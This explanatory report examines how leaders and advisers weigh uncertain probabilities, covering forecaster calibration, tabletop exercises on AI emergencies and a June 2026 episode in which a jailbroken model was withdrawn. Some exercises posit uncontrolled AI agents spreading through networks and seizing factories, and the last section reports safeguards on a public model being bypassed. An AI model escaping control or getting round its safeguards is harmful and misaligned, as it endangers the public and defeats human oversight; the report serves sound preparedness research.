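Several researchers have tested elected officials. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* covers the largest group, with three experiments on 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. On average, they gave less weight to imprecise estimates and unrepresentative samples, as they should. Yet most still treated unreliable evidence as informative, and politicians who were more professional did no better. When the reported effect was large, weak evidence persuaded them as much as strong evidence did. A warning of an emergency is a claim about a very large effect, so leaders may react to the size of the threat and miss how weak the evidence for it is.

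In 2025, Bergan and colleagues reported more hopeful results in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* They showed 232 elected local officials in the United States real evidence on policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support by about one point out of seven, while weak evidence barely changed it. An earlier Danish experiment, described in Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, found that giving politicians more evidence strengthened the opinions they already held. Both studies concerned familiar policies. In a new kind of emergency, leaders will still have opinions about their advisers, but they may have fewer settled opinions to defend.

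Training may also help. Pereira's *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* reports a trial that ended in January 2025 and involved 3,521 local politicians. A course on using evidence improved their statistical literacy, but political constraints still affected how they used it.

### From a questionnaire to a crisis room

Friedman and Zeckhauser say that a survey cannot reproduce the mixture of pressures in a real decision. They warn against using their results to predict how strongly leaders would support a real raid, or how large an effect a changed sentence would have. Unlike historical cases, such experiments can show whether a change in wording makes a difference when everything else stays the same.

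Some evidence suggests that the direction of the effects will carry over. Officials and online readers mostly reacted alike, and *In a league of their own*, a comparison of Dutch local politicians with students, found that the politicians largely judged and decided like everyone else. Obama's response to the percentages before the Abbottabad raid also fits, since he ended up less sure than most of his advisers.

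However, the officials had an easier task than a leader would. They read a short, tidy text, and the 2017 scenario repeated its five probabilities at the end. No adviser interrupted, nobody had a career at stake, and neither research team tested what happens when officials have only a minute to answer. Haste could weaken the effect of numbers, because using them takes some work. A reader of the Manbij scenario had to multiply 65 percent by 80 percent to learn that the raid had a 52 percent chance of success.

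In a crisis, the adviser should do that sum beforehand and say, "We think there's about a 52 percent chance of getting the hostages out alive, and about a 46 percent chance that the raid fails and ISIS kills them."

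## Scoring real judgments: how well calibrated advisers are

An adviser who says "52 percent" helps a leader only if the adviser's figures are well calibrated. Governments seldom check this. US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting data on calibration because it could expose their analysts to excessive criticism. Researchers have nevertheless scored several large sets of judgments and found errors in both directions.

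### How often "90 percent" is right

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials between 2015 and 2023 at defense colleges in Canada, Norway and the United States and at NATO's own college. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and nearly three-quarters were serving military officers. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

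Statements that the officials rated at 90 percent were true 58 percent of the time. Even when they answered 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something about the subjects. But their overconfidence roughly canceled out the benefit of that knowledge, and 96 percent of them would have scored better by being less certain of every answer.

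Before the survey, a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their average score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 for those who had not read this material, and almost all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. The gain was modest because these officials still scored worse than they would have by answering 50 percent every time. Each person took only one survey, so Friedman could not tell whether the lesson lasted, but it would not need to last long if someone gave the same reminder at the start of a crisis meeting.

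### The same question asked both ways

The officials were more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Statements they rated at 90 percent were true 57 percent of the time, an error of 33 points, while statements they rated at 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time, an error of 22 points. The survey's wording might have caused this bias, so Friedman randomly gave people opposite versions of the same question. Half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more.

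Apart from a tie, exactly one of these statements must be true, so if one group's average answer is 60 percent, the other's should be 40. Across 280 questions, the two averages added up to 110 percent instead of 100, and the total exceeded 100 for 244 of the questions. The answers were therefore about five points too high on average. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

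A leader's choice of question could therefore change the estimate. Advisers may give an attack a higher probability if they are asked whether a failure is an attack than if they are asked whether it is an accident. In 2002 US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman thinks the focus on a nuclear program may have encouraged the mistake, and he recommends dividing the probability among several explanations. If an AI service failed, advisers could give separate probabilities for an attack, a hidden fault, an ordinary outage and anything else that add up to 100 percent.

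### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

Surveys record first impressions, but governments usually want considered judgments. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from the Canadian unit that, under Barnes, attached numbers to its probability words. Fifteen analysts made these forecasts about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Barnes was judging his own unit's work, but two experts from outside the unit decided whether each event had happened.

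The forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, which averaged about eight percentage points. They were most underconfident about difficult questions and about those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that they could improve the forecasts by making them more extreme. Their best-fitting formula turns 75 percent into about 92 percent and 10 percent into about 1 percent.

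The sample leaves out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because they were worded too vaguely to tell whether they had come true. It also leaves out forecasts that said only that something "could" or "might" happen. When Mandel and Barnes added these back and scored each as a 50 percent forecast, the Brier score rose only to 0.097, so leaving them out doesn't explain the good results.

### American estimates that predicted too much

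Sherman Kent's Board of National Estimates did much worse at first at judging which countries wanted nuclear weapons. Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 such judgments from 1957 to 1966 and found that close to 80 percent of those he could test were correct, with most of the mistakes coming early. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* shows that judgments the agencies stated as certain were right 43 percent of the time in 1957 and 1958, and 94 percent of the time from 1960 to 1966. Brier scores calculated from the appendix's counts are about 0.38 for the early period and 0.12 for the later one.

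The early errors were mainly false positives. The agencies expected countries such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany to seek nuclear weapons that they never built. Miller concludes that the agencies learned from these failures, and his appendix considers several other explanations for the improvement. Spy satellites were new, but they mostly photographed other countries' programs. Turnover on Kent's board doesn't explain the improvement either, because the board kept as many of its 1957 members in 1960 as in 1958, while accuracy rose from 56 to 92 percent. The agencies also didn't simply become vaguer. Accuracy improved most for countries they had marked as intelligence targets in 1958, which suggests they had recognized where they knew too little.

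Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, studied 99 forecasts from 41 more recent American reports, each giving the agreed view of experts from several intelligence agencies. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two analysts, the estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more.

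The implied forecasts were poorly calibrated. The reports, as their readers understood them, mostly overstated the chance that something would happen. Readers put 24 events at between 60 and 80 percent, and eight of them happened. Of the 22 events they put near even, two happened, and of the 29 they put at between 20 and 40 percent, one did. "Overconfident" is not quite the right description of these forecasts, because a forecast of 30 percent for events that almost never happen is too uncertain.

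It's hard to know how much of this error came from the authors, who might have meant 10 percent by a phrase that a reader took as 30. Stastny and Lehner may also have introduced error by turning most passages into narrower questions, such as whether a conflict would kill at least 100 people within a week, but the average error was about the same on the 28 questions that kept the reports' looser wording. A leader would receive the forecast as readers understood it, whatever the authors meant.

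The readers still learned something from the reports' reasoning. On 37 occasions a reader's estimate moved away from the report's forecast, and on 32 of those the reader became more accurate. If an adviser gave only the odds, a leader would lose that chance to notice a mistake.

### Does review make advisers more cautious?

Quick intuition may make people too certain, while review by managers and colleagues may make them too cautious. Friedman's officials answered alone, with little at stake. The Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts to a manager, and Mandel and Barnes think this accountability made them careful. The analysts were more cautious on hard and important questions, which fits that explanation.

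The American studies show that review alone doesn't make analysts cautious. Kent's board reviewed the proliferation estimates of 1957 and 1958, and several agencies agreed on the reports that Stastny and Lehner scored. The 1984 estimate on Soviet fears also went through formal review and was still too certain for its evidence. Friedman notes that discussion can reduce individual biases, leave them unchanged, or make them worse when everyone thinks alike.

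The Canadian unit differed from the surveyed officials in other ways too. Its analysts were specialists forecasting events in their own regions, and they could leave out a question or use a vague word when they were unsure. The officials had to answer every question, including those outside their field. The Canadians also wrote down a number that a manager could challenge, while most American reports didn't include one. Any of these differences could explain the Canadians' better record, and we can't tell from a single unit which one mattered.

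The first hours of a crisis will probably produce judgments more like those in Friedman's survey. Advisers will have little time to check their intuitions, and many will be senior officers and officials, like the people he surveyed, speaking outside their specialty. If the crisis lasts for days, formal estimates will follow, but those could err in either direction. Fear of blame can encourage caution, but it may also make an agency that has just missed a threat too ready to see the next one.

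A leader therefore needs to know who is giving the "10 percent" estimate. When the Canadian unit said 10 percent, the correction formula suggests the actual chance was about 1 percent. In Friedman's survey, statements rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. In the case of the faulty AI service, that difference determines whether a leader should leave the service on (at 1 percent) or shut it down immediately (at 32 percent).

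Friedman advises officials to treat 90 percent as closer to 60, and 10 percent as closer to 40. This is reasonable for questions like his, but applying it to rare disasters would be dangerous for a leader. About half of the statements people saw in his paired questions were true by design, whereas most alarms about an AI system may be false. If one in twenty similar alarms has proved real, an overconfident adviser's estimate of 1 percent should probably move toward 5 percent, not toward 40.

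### Overconfidence in words and in numbers

Switching from numbers to words would not remove the bias. Some officials in the 2025 study answered with phrases instead of percentages, and Friedman found that this made no meaningful difference to his results. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for statements that other officials rated at 95 percent.

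This result can be reconciled with the 2017 experiment, in which using percentages made officials more overconfident. The 2025 study tested whether the same bias appears in both formats, while the earlier experiment measured how much worse it was in one of them. Officials can be badly overconfident in words and somewhat more so in numbers. The two results aren't fully independent, because the 2025 data seem to include one of the groups from 2017.

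Phrases for low probabilities were also unreliable. When officials said there was a "remote chance" that a statement was true, it was true 12 percent of the time. A leader who took the phrase to mean less than 5 percent would have left the AI service on when it was better to shut it down immediately.

### What rounding to a phrase throws away

Using words instead of percentages also discards information, and the loss is greatest when the adviser is good. Friedman and colleagues measured the loss with their 888,328 forecasts, made by 1,832 people between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, part of a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the verbal category it would fall into, then scored the forecasts again. On a scale with only "low", "moderate" and "high", for example, 70 and 99 percent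 would both become 83 percent.

The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became. "Superforecasters" were the top 2 percent of participants each year.

| Categories after rounding | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, as with "we believe" | 31% worse | 15% worse | 562% worse |
| Three, as with low, moderate and high confidence | 12% worse | 6% worse | 236% worse |
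| Seven of equal width | 1.9% worse | 0.5% worse | 40% worse |
| The seven in US directive ICD 203 | 0.7% worse | 0.5% worse | 6% worse |

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original errors were small. If someone gives an event a 1 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7 percent, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal categories, raises the score to about 0.005, which is about fifty times worse but still very good.

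Using the current American scale reduces accuracy by less than 1 percent for most people, so the loss is a weak argument for insisting on numbers. But the test assumed that readers know the official scale and take the midpoint of each band, and surveys show that few do. A Brier score also doesn't account for the leader's threshold for acting. The American scale labels 7 percent "very unlikely", a band with a midpoint of 12.5 percent. In the AI service case, rounding 7 percent to that midpoint would change the decision from waiting a day to shutting down immediately.

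When the forecasters could choose any figure, they used multiples of five about three-quarters of the time. In the middle of the scale, advisers can probably round to the nearest five percentage points. Below 10 percent, smaller steps are worth the effort, because the difference between 2 and 7 percent can change what a leader should do.

### The record of forecasts about AI

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated various risks to humanity and shorter-term developments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent.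 Across that question and three on other AI tests, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25 percent and superforecasters 10 percent.

The same people expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate new technology in general. Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither experts nor superforecasters, as individuals, beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially.

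Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 people, a more specialized group in which most had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems | 40% | 40.7% |
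| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level from low to medium | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high | 30% chance | Yes |
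| OpenAI raises its level for models acting autonomously from low to medium | 65% chance | Yes |

The forecasters did well on mathematics and slightly overestimated progress in software. They were furthest off on several questions more relevant to an emergency, such as cybersecurity skill and help with biological weapons. Epoch AI suggests that they underestimated the cybersecurity score partly because they did not extend existing trends. For the three risk levels, the median forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, no better than answering 50 percent each time. Three related questions are too few to judge calibration, but the results give a leader little reason to rely on such forecasts.

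Forecasts made in 2026 went out of date even faster. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the growth the panel expected over eight months had happened before the survey closed.

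In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd had a stake in the result because he had argued in 2025 that AI might advance very quickly, but he found that his own forecasts had been too slow as well.

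These results aren't fully independent, because one unexpectedly fast trend could have made forecasters wrong on many questions at once. Anyone who raises every estimate to compensate may overshoot. Still, the results give a leader good reason to question an adviser who says that no existing AI system could have done what a warning describes, since that judgment may rest on tests that are a few months old.

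### Experts who disagree about catastrophe

Experts differ much more about the worst outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Structured debate hardly brought the two groups closer. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction. That figure isn't directly comparable with the tournament's, because the survey asked a broader question and recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and social media.

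Past accuracy can't yet show whose estimates of long-term risk to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between how well participants had done on short-term questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were. A superforecaster's good record on elections and wars is therefore weak evidence for a low estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, and the same is true of an expert's better record on AI tests and a high estimate.

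Similar disagreements could affect advice in an emergency, even when advisers see the same evidence. Suppose one adviser starts with a 0.4 percent chance that an AI system has escaped its operators' control, and another starts with 3 percent. They then receive a report that both consider five times as likely if the system has escaped as if it hasn't. The first adviser's estimate rises to about 2 percent and the second's to about 13 percent. If the costs were the same as in the AI service case, the first should recommend waiting a day and the second an immediate shutdown.

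The advisers should give their starting figures and explain how much the report changed those figures, because a leader who hears only "2 percent" and "13 percent" might think that they disagree about the report. The leader can then see that the dispute is about how often such systems escape, and ask what past incidents show. Advisers should also say that their figures rest partly on judgment that nobody has been able to score.

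AI forecasting systems could give leaders another estimate alongside their advisers'. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Researchers don't yet know how well they handle conditional questions, such as how likely the damage is to spread if the government shuts a system down. A leader in an emergency would need answers to that kind of question. The forecasting system would also need to work without relying on the model under suspicion.

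## Simulated AI emergencies: what players do with uncertain evidence

Few leaders have had to handle an AI emergency, so researchers simulate them and watch how people respond. RAND, an American research organization, runs exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts dispute the definition. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven, one of its researchers. They took more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people for each two-hour session. An undated RAND web page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the later number of sessions in the hundreds. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, covers 26 sessions on economic disruption alone, the last of them in May 2026.

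In the security scenarios, players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players and answers their questions, then the players discuss options and recommend what the president should do. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and they repeat these steps. The players receive estimates as a leader would, but an imaginary president makes the final decision.

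### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a simulated crisis, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but players get no information about who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that the attack was carried out by uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread through the world's networks and begun taking over factories. The agents' goals are unknown.

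In all four sessions the players discussed who was most likely to have done it, because their response depended on the answer.

| Suspected culprit | Response the players favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

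The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time, so players wanted the government to invest in faster attribution. But investigators in a real crisis may be able to give only a probability, and leaders need to know more than the most likely culprit to choose a response.

Suppose the culprit must be either China or a rogue AI. Confronting China would do 100 units of harm if an AI was responsible, and cooperating would do 40 if China was. The right choice in either case does no harm. If p is the probability that China did it, cooperating has an expected harm of 40p and confronting has an expected harm of 100(1 − p), so confrontation is better only when p is above about 71 percent. The committee should therefore cooperate at 60 percent, even though China is the more likely culprit, and confront at 80 percent. The official American scale allows an adviser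 to say "likely" in both cases.

### Acting before anyone knew the cause

Without waiting to identify a culprit, the players recommended "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. In every session they also wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, but they doubted that the government had the means to do it.

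Looking for no-regret options is sensible, as the partial shutdown in the AI service example showed. But isolating a data center can be regretted, because if it turns out that the data center was not compromised, its customers have lost their service for nothing. The players knew emergency measures would have side effects and asked for estimates of the social and economic damage. To apply an action threshold, they would also need to know the probability that a particular data center was compromised.

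Players feared further attacks and said that uncertainty about what was coming next would make them favor more aggressive responses and preventive steps, even disruptive ones. The officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's survey had leaned toward gathering more information. The different scenarios may explain this, since the officials were considering whether to start an operation, while the players faced an attack that had already killed people and might resume at any time. An adviser who says "we don't know whether there will be another attack" therefore risks giving some listeners a reason to wait and others a reason to take drastic action. A rough probability would give both groups the same starting point.

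### Questions about likelihood, without numbers

Smith and colleagues sorted the players' concerns into seven issues. Besides the culprit, further attacks and side effects, players wanted to know which systems the government could switch off separately, which infrastructure was most vulnerable, how the public would react and what the rogue AI intended. They also wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. Because they had no list of weak points, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors.

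Several of these are questions about likelihood, but the researchers don't record any player asking for a probability or any briefer giving one. This is only weak evidence of what people said, because the notetakers were listening for issues, capabilities and plans. They could easily have recorded a remark like "what are the odds that it's China?" as "attribution".

The design also gave players little chance to use probabilities, because they went straight from no information about the culprit to official confirmation. In a real crisis they might hear "30 percent" on Monday and "60 percent" on Wednesday, and have to decide whether to change course. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future sessions might be able to attribute the attack quickly. RAND could then brief half of the groups in words and half in numbers, as Friedman and colleagues did on paper, and see whether the groups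 chose differently.

The clearest recorded split among the players was over the role of the public. In the two sessions where this came up, some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed and make the damage worse. The players did not reach agreement in either session, but both groups wanted a plan for public messages.

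### Claims that nobody could check

Disagreement about technical evidence affected the recommendations more in another RAND scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims that its system has already achieved AGI and asks for government support.

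Players had to judge whether these claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such developments quickly. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently.

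A probability can't settle such a dispute until everyone agrees on what the event is. An adviser who gives a 40 percent chance that the company has built AGI may mean a system that matches human experts, while a listener may imagine one that gives its owner a permanent lead over every rival. Kennedy's odds of "war" were ambiguous in the same way. A more useful estimate would be a 40 percent chance that the system can break into a well-defended military network without human help.

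*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in which 119 participants dealt with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The virus causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' advice depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. Neither phrase specifies the size of the effect. One player might call AI a game changer if it doubled the number of groups able to make such a virus, and another only if the number rose a hundredfold. The players' highest priority was better surveillance and early warning, which would give them more evidence, but they would still have to decide how to describe it.

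*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had public funding, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them, even though the developer had an interest in the answer. The government also had a reason to accept a reassuring estimate, because acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product.

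The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem when they could have been responding. Afterward they called for escalation thresholds agreed in advance and for independent experts to evaluate AI risks. They also found that giving specific, practical information to the organizations most exposed to the attacks was more useful than issuing a broad warning or saying nothing.

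Players in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) had to deal with several uncertain reports at once. The institute, an American think tank, ran the simulation that April at a symposium in Washington. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure followed, along with a report that China might have achieved AGI. Participants played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments. They debated how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate. In its account, the institute does not report what they decided or whether anyone estimated how likely the incident was. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

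### Players and designers

The four Robot Insurgency sessions involved 50 players. Seven were current or former government principals, people at the level of the committee they were portraying, and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session had no principals, and nine of its 12 players were junior analysts. The researchers changed the scenario slightly between sessions, so the sessions are not exact repetitions. They plan to judge which policies are best only after many more sessions.

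Some other exercises have involved people closer to power. In May 2026 Sunnylands, a California retreat center, hosted a RAND gathering for senior security officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff and leaders of AI labs, which included a "cyber surprise" exercise (Sunnylands, 2026). In an exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, members of Congress considered how to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. But even serving leaders know that an exercise will end on time and that nobody will die because of what they recommend.

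The designers also decide what caused the crisis in each scenario. RAND's team chose a loss of control for Robot Insurgency because the harm could be very large, although they accepted that it was unclear how it would happen. The sessions therefore provide no evidence about how likely a rogue AI attack is. People who agreed to join an AGI exercise will probably also suspect an AI sooner than officials would after a real cyberattack.

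In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that such scenarios can also mislead people outside the room. Writing about reports that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major cyberattack, he complains that news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. In his view, advocates of cybersecurity have followed the same script for thirty years. His criticism applies less to RAND's researchers, since Girven describes their goal as preparedness, not prediction. But someone who plays through a vivid scenario can easily come to remember it as a worst-case estimate. Organizers could reduce this danger by closing each session with how likely the designers think the scenario is and how much they disagree.

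### Grades for severity but not for likelihood

The European officials wanted thresholds for deciding when an AI incident had become a national crisis. A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found that AI companies had no consistent approach to escalating risks, and that detection relied heavily on the companies' own tests and monitoring. It recommended shared criteria for detection, well-defined escalation protocols and regular exercises. The two studies support each other, but they are not independent, because two researchers worked on both.

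China has begun to write official plans for AI emergencies. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, have also proposed grading incidents by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They placed 12 scenarios from earlier literature on this scale, using economic impact as a stand-in for both measures.

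They say they don't estimate the likelihood of specific scenarios. They do call it "highly unlikely" that society will never face a loss-of-control threat, but give no figure or date, so a leader couldn't use this to decide what to do on a particular day. They hope clearer definitions will prevent people from "crying wolf". Their scale can stop someone from giving a minor failure an alarming name, but not from sounding the alarm about an extreme event that has a one in a million chance of being real.

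Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three severity classes, numbered 0 to 2, each with a set of responses. He also separates accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise them, from cases in which an AI intentionally undermines human control. The Robot Insurgency players wanted to make a similar distinction but had no way to do it. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and argues that the response should still work even if both are poor.

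That is hard to accept for the most drastic measures. In the highest class, he would shut down critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. Leaders need to judge how likely the report is to be true before they can tell whether the danger is above the action threshold for such a measure. Gruetzemacher replies in part that catastrophic incidents may be easier to detect than smaller ones. That may be true once the damage is widespread, but Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

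None of these grades includes a probability. This matters most at the start of an incident, when advisers don't yet know what they are grading. On the first day of Robot Insurgency, an adviser who graded the most likely explanation might report an ordinary foreign cyberattack, while one who graded the worst explanation would report a threat to humanity. A leader who heard only the grade wouldn't know which method the adviser had used. Friedman recommends dividing the probability among the explanations, which would avoid this confusion. An adviser could say, "We think there's a 70 percent chance that people are behind this, a 25 percent chance of an AI failure that we can contain at great cost, and a 5 percent chance of one that we may not be able to contain."

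A scale can also grade the evidence instead of the harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels, starting at Level 0 for normal operation. At Level 1, researchers have seen warning signs only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers either isolated incidents in systems people are using or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. The levels therefore partly indicate how reliable the evidence is, which is one part of confidence. But a leader who hears "Level 2" can't tell whether anything has happened outside a laboratory, or how likely a loss of control is.

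*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that even carefully designed escalation rules won't work if there are gaps in the agreed definitions or the data, and it lists loss of control among the areas with the weakest definitions. Missing data is less of an obstacle if the trigger for escalation is itself a probability. A government could decide in advance that its crisis committee will meet whenever advisers put the chance of a serious loss of control above 5 percent. Advisers could then call a meeting before they had proof, and the committee wouldn't have to spend its first hour arguing over whether the event counted as a crisis.

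In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) use probabilities to help set thresholds. They use Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked events with probabilities that show how each event depends on others. New evidence about one event changes the estimated chances of the rest. For example, if investigators found that an attack had used stolen Chinese government software, the network could show how far this should raise the probability that China was responsible, while allowing for the chance that someone else had planted the software. For events that have rarely or never happened, the starting probabilities must come largely from expert judgment, so an expert's overconfidence can distort the final figure.

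## June 2026: two AI models withdrawn within a day of a warning

In June 2026, senior American officials had a few hours to judge a technical warning about a powerful AI model, and the people who knew most about it worked for companies with billions of dollars at stake. Players in simulated AI emergencies had already faced the same kind of problem.

The model was Fable 5, made by the AI company Anthropic. In April, Anthropic had given a small group of companies access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could repair their own systems first. On 9 June the company released two successors that shared one underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around such safeguards.

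### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), in Politico, gives a slightly different version from a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback.

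On Friday morning Bessent met with White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials. That afternoon, officials spoke by phone three times with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but he did not agree to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model without a license. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

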